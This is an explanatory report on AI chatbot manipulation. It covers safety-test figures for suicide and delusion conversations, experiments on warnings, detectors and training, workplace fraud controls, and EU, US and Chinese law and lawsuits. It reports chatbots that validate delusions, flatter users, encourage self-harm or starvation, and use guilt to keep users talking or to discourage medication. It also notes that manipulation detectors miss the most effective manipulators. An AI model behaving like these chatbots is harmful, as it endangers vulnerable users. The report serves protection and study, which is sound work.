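Users in crisis need a different kind of protection, because often no one has told the chatbot to manipulate them. Companies train their models to recognise signs of suicide risk or delusion, avoid endorsing dangerous beliefs and suggest getting help from a person. In August 2025 OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could weaken as a conversation grew longer. That October it reported that GPT-5 responded as intended more than 95% of the time in long, difficult conversations.

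Anthropic's results from December 2025 show how much the length of the test matters. The company checked how often two of its models responded appropriately to users who might be at risk of suicide or self-harm:

| Test | Claude Opus 4.1 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| A single message | 97% | 99% |
| A longer simulated conversation | 56% | 86% |
| Continuing a real conversation begun by an older model | 36% | 70% |

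The two models look equally safe on single messages, but the longer tests reveal a serious weakness in the older model and a large improvement in the newer one. The last test is the hardest, probably because the model has to depart from the replies already in the conversation. *DelusionEval*, the outside test that replayed harmed users' chats, also found that replies were less safe after a long history of messages.

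A company's own figures can look far better than an outsider's. xAI reports that Grok 4.20 validated users' delusions in 2% of its audit scenarios, down from 8% for Grok 4.1, while *DelusionEval* found a rate of about 70% for one version of the model. The two tests are not directly comparable, because xAI used scenarios generated by an automated tool, whereas *DelusionEval* used real conversations that had already gone wrong and counted more kinds of reply as delusional. *DelusionEval* is probably the better guide to how the model would respond to someone who has already spent weeks building a delusion with a chatbot.

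## What protects individuals and organisations?

Someone can remove the safeguards inside a model, so people and organisations also need their own defences. The most useful ones tell people what a chatbot is trying to achieve, or block a harmful action even after a manipulator has fooled someone. Several others make people more suspicious of an AI without making them less likely to do what it says.

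### Do labels and warnings reduce persuasion?

Telling people that AI wrote a message does not seem to make it less persuasive. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, showed 1,601 Americans an AI-written argument for one of four policies. Some were told that an AI wrote it, some were told that a human expert did, and the rest saw no label. The messages raised support by about 10 points on a 100-point scale, and the labels made no significant difference, although about 95% of those who saw the AI label believed it. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, cites an experiment in which people judged arguments less persuasive when they carried an AI label, but people can rate an argument poorly and still move toward its conclusion.

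Labelling a chatbot as AI adds little because people already know what they are talking to. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026), 1,500 UK adults chatted with an AI that was campaigning for a policy. One group saw no label, another saw a label, and a third saw the label and the chatbot's actual instructions, including the position it would argue for and the order to hide its aim. At least 98% of each group knew it was an AI, and 30% of those who saw no label later remembered seeing one.

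Three other experiments tested warnings about what an AI might do:

- Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, warned some of their 3,208 American participants that AI can have motives beyond accuracy and may present one side of an issue. Everyone then discussed politics with a chatbot that was trying to change their views.
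- Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, had 2,610 people discuss a real personal conflict with a chatbot that always took their side. Some saw a banner saying that it might agree with them even when they were wrong.
- Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, let 2,012 readers choose an e-book. They marked a fifth of the catalogue as sponsored at random and told some chatbots to promote those titles. One group got a warning about this and saw "Sponsored" labels.

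| What people saw | Effect |
|---|---|
| Label saying the chatbot is AI | Policy support rose 13.1 points, compared with 12.6 without the label |
| Label plus the chatbot's aim and instructions | Policy support rose 6.3 points |
| General warning that AI may try to persuade | Political attitudes moved 46% less |
| Warning that the chatbot may flatter | No reliable change in how right people felt or how willing they were to make amends |
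| Warning plus "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% chose a promoted book, compared with 61.2% without them (not statistically significant) |

Revealing the chatbot's instructions halved its influence, but fraudsters will not reveal theirs, so this defence works only where the law can compel operators to be honest. The general warning is more widely useful because it does not need the operator's cooperation. Adding which way the AI would argue did not make the warning more effective, and the warning did not significantly reduce people's trust in AI overall. However, people read it just before the conversation and gave their opinions right after, so it is unknown whether the warning would still work a week later.

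The warning about flattery made people trust the chatbot less and see it as less objective, yet they followed it about as much as before. The margins of error still allow for a small benefit, of up to 0.2 standard deviations, in how right people felt. People warned about a chatbot that argues against them have a reason to keep their own view, but when the chatbot agrees with them, a warning gives them no reason to prefer the other person's side. Ibrahim and colleagues also found that the banner did not make people feel less understood.

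The book buyers had less reason to resist because the researchers had chosen the sponsored titles at random, so those books were no worse than the others. When the researchers later revealed which titles the chatbot had promoted, most people who had kept their book instead of taking a dollar stood by that choice. The experiment shows that a "Sponsored" label is weak protection against a persuasive shopping chatbot, but it doesn't show that people would ignore the label when the product is harmful.

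### Training people before they meet a manipulator

LLMimic is a 15-minute tutorial in which a person plays the part of a language model in training. The player first predicts the next word in a sentence, then copies example answers, and finally picks the reply that human raters would reward. Along the way, the tutorial shows how a model picks up stereotypes, emotional appeals and manipulative language. Fan, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Train Yourself as an LLM*, tested it on 274 American adults, about half of whom watched a video on the history of AI instead. Each participant then met one of three chatbots:

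- one that asked for a donation to Save the Children
- one that tried to get money by any means, without offering a cause
- one that helped book a hotel and favoured certain "featured" hotels.

Participants knew that they would not pay any real money. Across the three scenarios, the odds that the chatbot succeeded were 42% lower after the tutorial (odds ratio 0.58, p = .045). In the video group, 32.4% agreed to pay the chatbot that had no cause. If the odds ratio applied equally there, the tutorial would reduce that share to:

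odds = (0.324 / 0.676) × 0.58 ≈ 0.278

share = 0.278 / 1.278 ≈ 22%

The 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio runs from 0.34 to 0.99, which would put the share between 14% and 32%. If the tutorial had no effect, a difference at least this large would appear about 4.5% of the time (the p-value), just under the usual 5% limit. A few people deciding differently could have pushed the result over that limit, so it needs repeating with a larger sample.

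The tutorial may teach people to resist influence in general rather than bad influence in particular, since the chatbot's success rate fell in the charity scenario too. Trained participants who agreed to pay pledged more to the charity than untrained ones did ($72 against $63) and less to the chatbot with no cause ($43 against $61). That could be a sign of better judgement, but the money was imaginary and the groups were small. The hotel results suggest the opposite, because trained participants rated the booking chatbot as more truthful than untrained ones did, even though it relied heavily on biased information and claims of scarcity.

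The psychologist William McGuire developed an older approach, inoculation, in 1961. It warns people that someone will try to mislead them, then shows them a weakened example of the tactic and explains what is wrong with it. *From Diagnosis to Inoculation* (2026) describes a field experiment that showed 90-second videos of this kind to about 5.4 million YouTube users. It also cites a 2010 meta-analysis which found that inoculation also protects people against arguments it didn't mention.

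How quickly the benefit fades depends on the format. Maertens, Roozenbeek and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological booster shots targeting memory increase long-term resistance against misinformation*, ran five experiments with 11,759 people. A text about misleading claims on climate science had an effect of 0.74 standard deviations immediately, 0.38 after 8 days and 0.28 after 29. Videos could also work for a month. The effect of a game in which players spread fake news fell from 0.78 to 0.24 after 9 days and was no longer statistically significant. How much people remembered was the best predictor of how long the protection lasted, so short reminders should help. These experiments used fixed messages, though, and a chatbot can change tactics when one fails.

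### Software that flags manipulation

The most impressive result for a warning tool comes from *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*. In its experiment, 488 people asked for advice from a chatbot with a harmful hidden aim. After the third reply, about half of them saw a notice that the chatbot could be manipulative. From then on, the tool tagged manipulative replies, and people could click to see the exact phrase, the tactic and the aim behind it. Beliefs moved 3.3 points toward the chatbot's aim with the tool, 78% less than the 15.3 points without it.

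But the chatbot planned each tactic before writing, and the tool displayed that plan, so it did not have to detect anything. When the researchers tried a real detector on 100 replies, it agreed with two human judges barely more often than chance, and the judges agreed only moderately with each other. The comparison group also got no warning. A general warning can roughly halve persuasion by itself, so the opening notice may account for much of the tool's apparent effect.

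*Detecting Malicious AI Agents Through Simulated Interactions* (Pi, Becker and Bettison, 2025) measured how often a detector makes mistakes. Language models played both the users and the assistants, with some assistants instructed to steer users toward bad decisions. The detector almost never flagged an honest assistant, but it missed 73% of the malicious ones. Scoring each conversation from 0 to 10 and flagging anything above a low threshold cut the misses to 20%. The researchers chose the threshold that worked best on those same conversations, so it would probably do worse on new ones. Assistants that planned their strategy in advance got more compliance from users but lower manipulation scores, so the detector was weakest against the most effective manipulators.

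Even a fairly accurate detector would raise many false alarms if manipulation is rare. Suppose 100 of 10,000 conversations are manipulative, and a detector catches 80% of them but wrongly flags 5% of the rest. It would give 80 correct warnings and 495 false ones. About six warnings in seven would be wrong, so users would soon learn to ignore the detector.

A user can also ask a second AI to assess what the first one wrote. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment* (2025) found that talking with an AI helps people with the claim under discussion but doesn't make them better at judging the next one. A user would therefore have to keep consulting the second AI, which may be no more trustworthy than the first. Models trained on similar data can make the same errors, and a sycophantic assistant will tend to support whatever account the user gives it.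 Users are safer if they paste in the original messages instead of summarising them, and ask for the best case against acting. Agreement between two chatbots should count for much less than agreement between two people who have checked the facts separately.

### Habits that don't depend on spotting the trick

Few people challenge a manipulative chatbot, even with warnings on the screen. Users of the *DISARM* tool questioned the chatbot's motives in fewer than 5% of their messages and asked for sources or proof in about 1%. They went along without resistance in 40%. Those who went along more often also changed their beliefs more, although people who were already persuaded would object less.

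Knowing the subject may not help much either. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) tested persuasion on questions of physics, logic and probability. People with more expertise gave better first answers, but a willingness to think carefully seemed to protect them more than expertise did. Careful thought takes effort, which a tired or frightened person may not manage. Simple rules set in advance, such as never sending money on the day someone asks for it, are more dependable.

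Waiting protects people against false deadlines and gives them time to check claims that came too fast to verify during the conversation. Persuasion also fades. In the political experiments, its effect fell by more than half after a month. A genuine offer will usually still be there the next morning, though the experiments don't show that one night is enough for persuasion to fade. Waiting helps much less against a companion chatbot or a romance scammer, because the next message arrives before the effect of the last one has worn off.

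Another person can help because they haven't spent hours in the conversation and have no relationship with the chatbot to protect. They should see the messages themselves, since someone already convinced will leave the doubtful parts out of a summary. In a 2019 survey of Americans and Canadians who had reported scams, those who lost money were more likely to have had nobody to discuss the offer with. Isolated people may differ in other ways, so this is modest evidence that talking to someone prevents losses.

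People need to check claims outside the conversation, because a manipulator can supply false sources as easily as false claims. Someone who gets an urgent message that appears to be from their bank should call the number printed on their card, not the one in the message. When a chatbot gives advice, it helps to look for what it left out, such as the side effects of a medicine or the fees on an investment.

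### When someone can't judge for themselves

A deluded person may believe they have checked everything, and someone who depends on a companion chatbot may have nobody else to ask. Friends and relatives then have to notice the problem. Warning signs include secrecy about the chats, lost sleep, withdrawal from other people, and talk of a special mission or a conscious AI that only the user understands.

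Little research directly addresses how to help people whose delusions involve a chatbot, so the best available advice comes from the treatment of delusions in general. Arguing about whether the belief is true tends to make the person defensive, and agreeing with it gives them more reason to believe it. A relative can instead acknowledge the fear or excitement, ask what the chatbot has been telling them, and offer help with something they both accept is a problem, such as exhaustion. Mocking the chatbot or suddenly taking the phone away could seem to confirm a belief that the family is the enemy.

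Persuading the person to ask the same question in a new chat with memory switched off may help. Moore and colleagues found that models gave less safe replies after a long chat history, so a new chat is more likely to contradict the delusion. It won't always do so, and it is no substitute for medical care.

Clinicians can ask about chatbot use as routinely as they ask about alcohol. They can ask how many hours a day the patient uses a chatbot, at what time of night, and whether it has advised the patient to stop medication or avoid anyone. With permission, they can also read some of the conversations, which may reveal a plan that the patient hasn't mentioned. Most of the Vanderbilt patients with chatbot-linked psychosis were in their first episode, and trials have shown that specialised early treatment at that stage reduces relapses and hospital stays.

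Asking someone directly about suicide does not give them the idea. If the person has a plan to hurt themselves or someone else, relatives should call emergency services, stay with the person if it is safe, and remove weapons or stockpiled medicine.

### Staff phishing training

Organisations often send employees fake phishing emails and show a training page to anyone who clicks. The largest field trials suggest this does very little. For *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, Ho, Mirian and colleagues randomly assigned more than 19,500 staff of a Californian healthcare organisation to one of four kinds of training page or to an error page with no advice. Over eight months, training lowered the failure rate by only about 2%. Employees who had recently completed their annual security course did no better than those who had taken it long ago.

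One reason is that few people read the training, and more than half of the sessions ended within 10 seconds. People who finished an interactive version were 19% less likely to click on a later email, but they may have been more careful to begin with. The choice of email mattered far more, since some fooled 1% or 2% of recipients and others about 30%. If a company sends an email that is easier to spot after its training, fewer people will click even if the training did nothing.

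Training can backfire. Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun (2021), in *Phishing in Organizations*, followed more than 14,000 employees of one company for 15 months and found that voluntary training pages made people more susceptible, perhaps by giving them a false sense that the company would protect them. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* analysed 17 campaigns at an American university with 19,341 staff. Staff who clicked on one fake email clicked on the next 20% of the time, compared with 9% for those who had not. Most of that gap was because some people click more than others, but clicking itself seems to have raised the chance of another click by 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points. Pages that urged staff to report suspicious emails largely removed this effect.

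Other measures in the company study worked better. A short warning above a suspicious email reduced dangerous clicks, and a longer explanation was not significantly more effective. Employees also used a button for reporting suspicious emails to expose hundreds of real phishing campaigns that the company had not seen before, and their reports could reveal a new campaign within minutes. Reporting works even if most employees are fooled, because the security team needs only a few early reports to block the message for everyone.

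### Stopping a fraudulent payment

More than half of the healthcare staff clicked on at least one fake email during the trial, so an organisation should assume that someone will eventually believe a fraudster. Its payment rules therefore have to stop a fraudulent payment even if nobody recognises the manipulation.

Suppose an accounts clerk receives an email on a Friday afternoon that appears to come from a regular supplier. AI has copied the supplier's usual style. The email contains new bank details and a request for £48,000 by five o'clock. A few minutes later, the clerk gets a call in an AI clone of the finance director's voice, telling them to hurry.

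The first check is to confirm the request through a separate, known channel. The clerk phones the supplier on the number already in the company's records, and the supplier says that its bank details haven't changed. Calling the number in the email would reach the fraudster, and a familiar voice or face is no longer proof of identity. In 2024, an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong became suspicious of a request for secret payments, but a video call with deepfaked colleagues reassured the employee, who sent about $25 million.

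If the clerk skips the call, a limit of, say, £10,000 on what one employee can authorise should stop the £48,000 payment. The fraudster might ask for five payments of £9,600, so the limit has to apply to the total sent to each account. A change of bank details should also trigger a review, whatever the amount.

The payment then goes to a second person for approval. This person has to make their own check, for example by comparing the account with earlier invoices and confirming that someone called the supplier. Suppose the clerk's check misses one fraud in ten and the second person's misses one in five. If they work independently, both will miss only:

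0.10 × 0.20 = 0.02, or one fraud in 50

But if the second person approves whatever the clerk has already accepted, the company still misses one in ten. Managers can also undermine the system by demanding exceptions when they are in a hurry, which teaches staff to skip the checks when the director calls urgently. The same rules suit requests for password resets or access to sensitive systems, where a second person can confirm who is asking before anyone grants the request.

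If a clerk sends the money anyway, reporting the mistake quickly matters most. A prompt report gives the bank a chance to freeze the money before the fraudster moves it, and lets the security team warn colleagues who have received the same email. A clerk who expects to be fired may wait days before telling anyone. Reporting without blame means that the company doesn't punish honest mistakes. It also doesn't punish staff for delaying a payment to check it, even if the urgent request turns out to be real and the director is annoyed at having to wait.

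## What does the law forbid, and who is liable?

The European Union bans AI systems that manipulate people into significant harm. The United States has no general ban, so American states and families mostly sue under older laws on defective products and dishonest marketing. Courts can convict a person who encourages a crime but not an AI, so when a chatbot encourages one, the dispute is over which person or company should be held responsible.

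### Article 5 of the EU's AI Act

The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, lists forbidden practices in Article 5. Two of them concern manipulation, and both bans have applied since February 2025. The Bundesnetzagentur's *Prohibited practices*, a summary by a German regulator, divides the first ban into four conditions. A system breaks the ban only if it meets all of them:

1. Someone places the AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
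2. It deploys subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
3. The objective or the effect is to materially distort people's behaviour.
4. This causes them significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

For the third condition, the Act specifies that the technique must appreciably weaken people's ability to make an informed decision and lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made.

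The European Commission first proposed to ban only subliminal techniques, which work below the level of awareness. The European Parliament then pushed to add manipulative and deceptive ones, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*. The Act's preamble also mentions techniques that people notice but can't resist, so a companion chatbot's obvious guilt trips could count as manipulative.

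The Future of Privacy Forum concludes that the ban applies even if nobody intended to manipulate anyone. The words "or the effect" support this reading, but the word "purposefully" counts against it. The question of intent matters most for behaviors a model acquired in training, such as flattery, because nobody planned them.

The second ban covers systems that exploit a vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. Like the first ban, it requires distorted behaviour and significant harm, but not a manipulative or deceptive technique. A system could therefore break it with true statements, for example by finding people in debt and offering them ruinous loans on the day their rent is due.

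The preamble says that harm can be physical, psychological or financial and can build up over time. It allows lawful psychological treatment and ordinary advertising that complies with other laws.

Article 5 requires both a bad method and a bad result. Using a false midnight deadline to sell someone a suitable sleeping tablet falls outside it, although EU consumer law already bans misleading sales tactics of this kind. The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* go through each condition of both bans. The guidelines are not binding, so the courts will ultimately decide what "significant" and "materially" mean.

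### Applying the test to a companion chatbot

Suppose a company sells a companion chatbot called Ivy and trains it to keep people talking. One user, Marek, lives alone and takes medication for bipolar disorder. For four months, Ivy pleads with him not to log off, claims to suffer when he is away and tells him that his sister wants to separate them. When he complains that his tablets make him feel distant, Ivy replies that he was more himself without them. He stops taking them and ends up in hospital.

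| Condition | Does Ivy meet it? |
|---|---|
| On the market or in use | Yes |
| Manipulative or deceptive technique | Probably, because the pleas exploit guilt and the company has no basis for the claims of suffering |
| Distorted behaviour | Probably for the medication, if Marek would otherwise have kept taking it |
| Significant harm | Yes for the hospital stay, no for a few extra minutes of chat |
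| Listed vulnerability (second ban only) | Probably, because bipolar disorder can be a disability |

The company's best defence to the first ban is that nobody wrote Ivy's lines or wanted Marek to stop his treatment. The preamble says that a company can break the ban without intending the harm, but it allows for outside factors that the company could not reasonably foresee or control. A defence based on outside factors would be weak if the company's own tests had shown Ivy discouraging medication.

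The hardest condition to prove is that Ivy changed Marek's decision, since people with bipolar disorder often stop their medication without a chatbot's influence. A regulator could compare Ivy's users with users of a version that doesn't plead or discuss medication. Because the Act also covers harm that is reasonably likely, the regulator would not have to wait until someone is hospitalized.

The second ban might not protect Marek if he were merely lonely, because loneliness is not on its list. Age is on the list, so he would meet that condition if he were 13.

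### European enforcement and the code of practice

National authorities enforce Article 5 and can fine a company up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The maximum for a company with a turnover of €1 billion is therefore €70 million. Fines have been possible since August 2025, but several countries missed that month's deadline for appointing an authority. No fine for manipulation under Article 5 seems to have been publicly reported yet.

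Developers of the most capable general-purpose models have separate duties to assess and reduce large-scale risks. The EU's code of practice, published in July 2025, describes one way to meet them. It names harmful manipulation as one of four risks that developers should always assess, alongside certain weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control over AI. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, xAI signed only its safety chapter, and Meta refused. Developers that don't sign still have the underlying duties, and since August 2026 the Commission has had the power to fine any developer that neglects them.

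The code addresses the strategic distortion of beliefs or behaviour in large populations or among people who make high-stakes decisions. A chatbot that worsens one user's delusion would not fit that description well, and it would probably also fall below Google DeepMind's threshold. Article 5 suits such cases better because it covers harm to a single person.

### American statutes

Several American states have passed laws on chatbots that form relationships with users or encourage harm. Three of them take quite different approaches:

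| State | Main rules | Who can sue |
|---|---|---|
| New York (since November 2025) | Companion chatbots must remind users that they are not human and have a procedure for signs of suicidal thoughts | The attorney general |
| California (since January 2026) | Similar rules, plus break reminders every three hours and limits on sexual content for users known to be minors | People injured by a violation |
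| Texas (since January 2026) | Nobody may develop or deploy AI with the intentional aim of encouraging self-harm, violence or crime | The attorney general |

California's law lets an injured person claim their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. An early version of the bill would also have restricted unpredictable rewards that keep people coming back, but legislators removed this. The final law relies heavily on reminders that the user is talking to a machine. Most users already know this, and in the labelling experiments an AI label barely reduced persuasion. The required procedures for suicidal users are more promising because they address what the chatbot does when a user is at risk.

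The Texas law comes closest to banning manipulation toward crime, but it requires intent. It would cover someone who builds a chatbot to recruit attackers, but probably not a company whose chatbot learned to agree with violent users.

The Federal Trade Commission can act against unfair or deceptive business practices. In September 2025 it ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character.AI, to explain how they test companion chatbots and protect children. That December, President Trump signed an order telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also called for a national law that would override state AI rules, except those on child safety.

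The states have continued to investigate. *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing* (Harvey, 2026) reports that New York's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI in June 2026 on behalf of 42 states, demanding records on how the company keeps users engaged and on ChatGPT's sycophancy. OpenAI replied that it had introduced age prediction and parental tools, and directed people in difficulty to human help, according to *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm* (Associated Press, 2026).

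### China's draft rules

China's internet regulator published draft rules in December 2025 for AI services that imitate human personality and engage users emotionally. Unlike the American laws, the draft regulates the user's relationship with the AI. It would forbid providers from designing their services to replace human company or make users emotionally dependent, and from stopping users who want to leave. The rule on leaving would cover many of the tactics companion apps use when users say goodbye.

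Providers must also watch for signs of dependence and extreme distress, and remind users to take a break after two hours of continuous use. If a user says they intend to kill themselves, a human must take over the conversation and contact a guardian or emergency contact.

These duties might have helped in cases where a user had told only a chatbot about a suicide plan. They also require companies to monitor users' emotions, and the same draft forbids content that the government considers a threat to national security. Users may be less willing to confide in a chatbot that can report them to their family.

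### What the lawsuits claim

American lawsuits mostly use four legal theories. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026), filed on 1 June against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, uses all of them.

A product has a **defective design** if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, or if its dangers outweigh its benefits and a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the dangers. Florida argues that OpenAI could have built a chatbot without the harmful features. Some research supports this kind of claim. The wellness app Flourish used none of the manipulative farewells found in other companion apps, and newer OpenAI models endorse delusions far less often than GPT-4o did. But many American courts limit the use of later safety improvements as evidence that an earlier product was defective.

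**Failure to warn.** Florida says OpenAI never warned users that ChatGPT might suggest self-harm or violence. A company can respond that a warning would have made no difference, citing an experiment in which a banner warning about flattery made people trust a chatbot less but did not reliably reduce its influence on them. A warning to parents might work better than one to users.

**Negligence.** This means failing to take reasonable care. The American judge Learned Hand proposed a well-known test in 1947, under which a company is negligent if

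B < P × L

where B is the cost of a precaution, P is the probability of the harm it would prevent, and L is the size of the loss. Suppose, as an invented example, that a safeguard costs $20 million a year and would save one user in 100 million. With 1.2 billion users, that is 12 lives. If a court values each at $10 million, the expected loss is $120 million and the company should have paid for the safeguard. Even a very rare harm can therefore justify an expensive precaution when a product has so many users.

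**Deceptive practices.** Under Florida law, a practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer to their detriment. Florida contrasts OpenAI's assurances about teenage safety with what it says the company knew. With this theory, Florida largely avoids the question of whether a death would have happened anyway, because the wrong is the misleading claim. The penalty is up to $10,000 for each wilful violation, so if a court counted 50,000 misled customers as separate violations, the maximum would be $500 million.

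Eight more states sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, each in its own courts: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. They allege that the company designed ChatGPT to be overly agreeable and to simulate compassion so that people would trust it and use it for longer, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026). The states want money and changes to ChatGPT, and some also want to restrict the development of self-improving AI.

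Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) points out that most or all of the alleged incidents may date from before August, when OpenAI released a version of ChatGPT for teenagers. That could affect what changes a court orders now, though it would not excuse earlier deception. The states reply that the new version may be no safer, and the campaign group Common Sense Media says some of its protections don't work as intended.

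Kentucky sued Character.AI in January 2026. According to newly public parts of the complaint, described in *Character.ai chatbots encouraged self-harm, lawsuit alleges* (Oberoi, 2026), one chatbot insulted a user who was worried about their weight and told them to starve. Another encouraged a user who was considering self-harm. The complaint alleges that some of the users were children but doesn't give ages for the individual examples. The company has since restricted open-ended chats for minors. Oberoi, a journalist, tested the current app and couldn't reproduce the behaviour, but a single test is weak evidence of how the app behaved in 2025.

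### The companies' defences, and rulings so far

Companies argue that a chatbot is a service or a form of expression, so the strict rules for defective products don't apply. They also dispute causation. OpenAI, for example, has pointed to Adam Raine's earlier suicidal thoughts and his use of the chatbot in breach of its terms. In the Florida State University case, OpenAI argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned. This argument concerns foreseeability, because a company is usually not liable for a crime it had no reason to expect.

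A 1996 federal law, Section 230, protects websites from liability for what other people post. It probably gives chatbot companies little help, because their own models write the replies.

The most important ruling so far came in May 2025, in a mother's suit against Character.AI and Google over the suicide of her 14-year-old son. Federal judge Anne Conway allowed most of the mother's claims to continue. She treated the app as a product for claims about its design, such as its lack of age checks, but not for claims about the ideas its characters expressed. The companies agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the design caused the death and no appeals court reviewed the judge's reasoning.

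Other rulings have been procedural. In September 2026 a federal judge sent Florida's suit against OpenAI back to state court (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*). Law360's *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models* reports that Florida has also asked for an order stopping OpenAI from offering ChatGPT to minors and from developing models without outside safeguards. Such an order would affect far more people than damages for one family, so a court will probably want strong evidence before granting it.

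### Is a chatbot's output protected speech?

The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects most speech, including a lot of harmful speech. If it protects chatbot output, many legal claims over what a chatbot wrote will fail.

Character.AI argued that its users have a right to receive words whatever their source. Developers can add that they shape a model's replies through training, much as an editor shapes a magazine. Letting officials punish "manipulative" output is also risky, because they might apply the word to political arguments they dislike. The opposing argument is that nobody at the company chose the words or meant anything by them. Conway declined to hold at that early stage that the output was speech, and the settlement left the question open. The widow suing OpenAI over the Florida State University shooting now argues that the First Amendment doesn't protect the company's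 conduct, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*.

This defence is weakest against claims about deceptive marketing, since the First Amendment doesn't protect misleading advertising. It is stronger against claims about design because, although a missing age check is plainly not speech, a chatbot's tendency to agree with users consists entirely of words.

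Even if a chatbot's output counts as speech, the First Amendment does not protect incitement. In *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), the Supreme Court held that the government can punish someone for advocating lawbreaking only if the speech is directed to producing imminent lawless action and is likely to produce it. A chatbot that urges an armed and angry user to act tonight could meet the imminence and likelihood requirements. One that encourages a user's grievance for months probably would not meet the imminence requirement. In either case, it is unclear how a reply can be "directed to" producing a crime that neither the model nor the company intended.

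The closest precedent concerns *Hit Man*, a murder manual from Paladin Press. In 1993 a hired killer in Maryland followed much of its advice when he murdered three people, and the victims' relatives sued the publisher. A trial judge dismissed the case under *Brandenburg*, but a federal appeals court revived it in 1997, holding that the First Amendment does not protect someone who intentionally helps a criminal by providing detailed instructions. Paladin settled in 1999, shortly before trial, so no jury decided whether it was liable.

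The case helps plaintiffs who sue over practical instructions, but its reach is limited because Paladin had conceded, for the purposes of that ruling, that it intended criminals to use the book. AI companies are unlikely to concede such intent, and most can point to safeguards meant to prevent criminal use.

### Encouraging a crime

In English law, someone who helps or encourages another person to commit a crime is an accessory, and courts can punish them as if they had committed it. The accessory must have intended to help or encourage, and have known the essential facts that made the act a crime. Krook cites a 1997 case in which the Court of Appeal accepted that very little encouragement is enough. If someone tells a man that they intend to kill his wife and he replies "oh goody", he could be an accessory to the murder. Encouraging a crime is also an offence in England even if nobody goes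 on to commit it.

American courts have punished people for encouragement too. In 2019 the highest court in Massachusetts upheld the manslaughter conviction of Michelle Carter, who as a teenager had pressed her boyfriend to go through with his suicide. The court rejected her argument that her words were protected speech.

Krook argues that a human who had written Sarai's replies to Jaswant Singh Chail would probably have been guilty as an accessory. The prosecution would still have had to prove intent, and the defence could have cited the messages telling Chail to live. But Sarai could not be prosecuted, because the law treats an AI as software, without legal personhood or a mind that could form an intention.

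Prosecutors can pursue only the people and companies behind an AI system. Florida opened a criminal investigation after reading the accused campus gunman's chats, according to the Florida Attorney General's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*. Uthmeier has since proposed new criminal penalties for companies whose AI aids or abets crimes, according to WFSU News' *Florida's attorney general seeks new penalties for chatbot companies abetting crimes* (2026). The proposal suggests existing law may not be enough, since it is hard to convict a company of intending violence that it tried to prevent.

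### People who don't know they are serving a crime

Someone who unknowingly carries out another person's crime is an innocent agent. In a 16th-century English case, Saunders gave his wife a poisoned apple, and she passed it to their child, who died. The court convicted Saunders of murder. His wife was not guilty because she did not know about the poison.

If an AI agent hired someone to rent a van for a robbery, the same principle would protect that person, provided they didn't know about the robbery. Someone who suspects a crime and deliberately avoids asking may still be liable. If a human user ordered the robbery, that user is guilty and the AI is in effect a tool.

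The principle fails when nobody involved has a guilty mind. If an AI agent sets up a pyramid scheme unprompted, the user didn't intend the crime, the developer didn't foresee it and the hired helpers may not know about it. Krook examines four parties in each of five scenarios and finds no liability in 9 of the 20 combinations. This count overstates the gap in liability, because five of the nine are the AI itself. In most of the scenarios, at least one human could be liable if they knew enough.

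A related problem arises when an agent commits a worse crime than the user requested. Krook relies on older cases in which foreseeing that an accomplice might go further was enough for guilt. The UK Supreme Court abandoned that rule in 2016, and foresight is now only evidence of intent. English law may therefore be more lenient toward such users than Krook suggests.

### Who should be liable?

Most proposals for closing the gap involve strict liability, which means liability without proof of intent or carelessness. Krook considers several options, each with a serious difficulty:

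| Party | Proposal | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| User | Strict liability for commonly known risks, as for the keeper of a dangerous animal, and a new crime of bypassing safeguards | An agent may do something it has never done before, and researchers bypass safeguards to test them |
| Hired person | A duty to check suspicious jobs, and strict liability for commonly known risks | Each task may look harmless by itself |
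| Developer | Strict liability for large-scale harm, as for chemical pollution, and judging a company's state of mind by its systems and policies | Attackers still find ways around good safeguards |
| The AI | Legal personhood and punishment | A user can simply start a new chat, and it is unclear what would deter a program |

Krook rejects the last option and favours some version of the others. Strict liability for hired people seems the hardest to justify, because they know the least about the plan and usually earn little from it. A duty to question odd requests, such as moving a stranger's money, would be fairer.

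Developers are much better placed than users to prevent harm, because they can test a model before release and see patterns across millions of conversations. But making them liable for every crime involving their models would give them a reason to refuse legitimate questions about medicines, weapons or suicide, including from people who need help. It would also do little about open models that someone else has modified, where the person who removed the safeguards is the more obvious one to hold liable.
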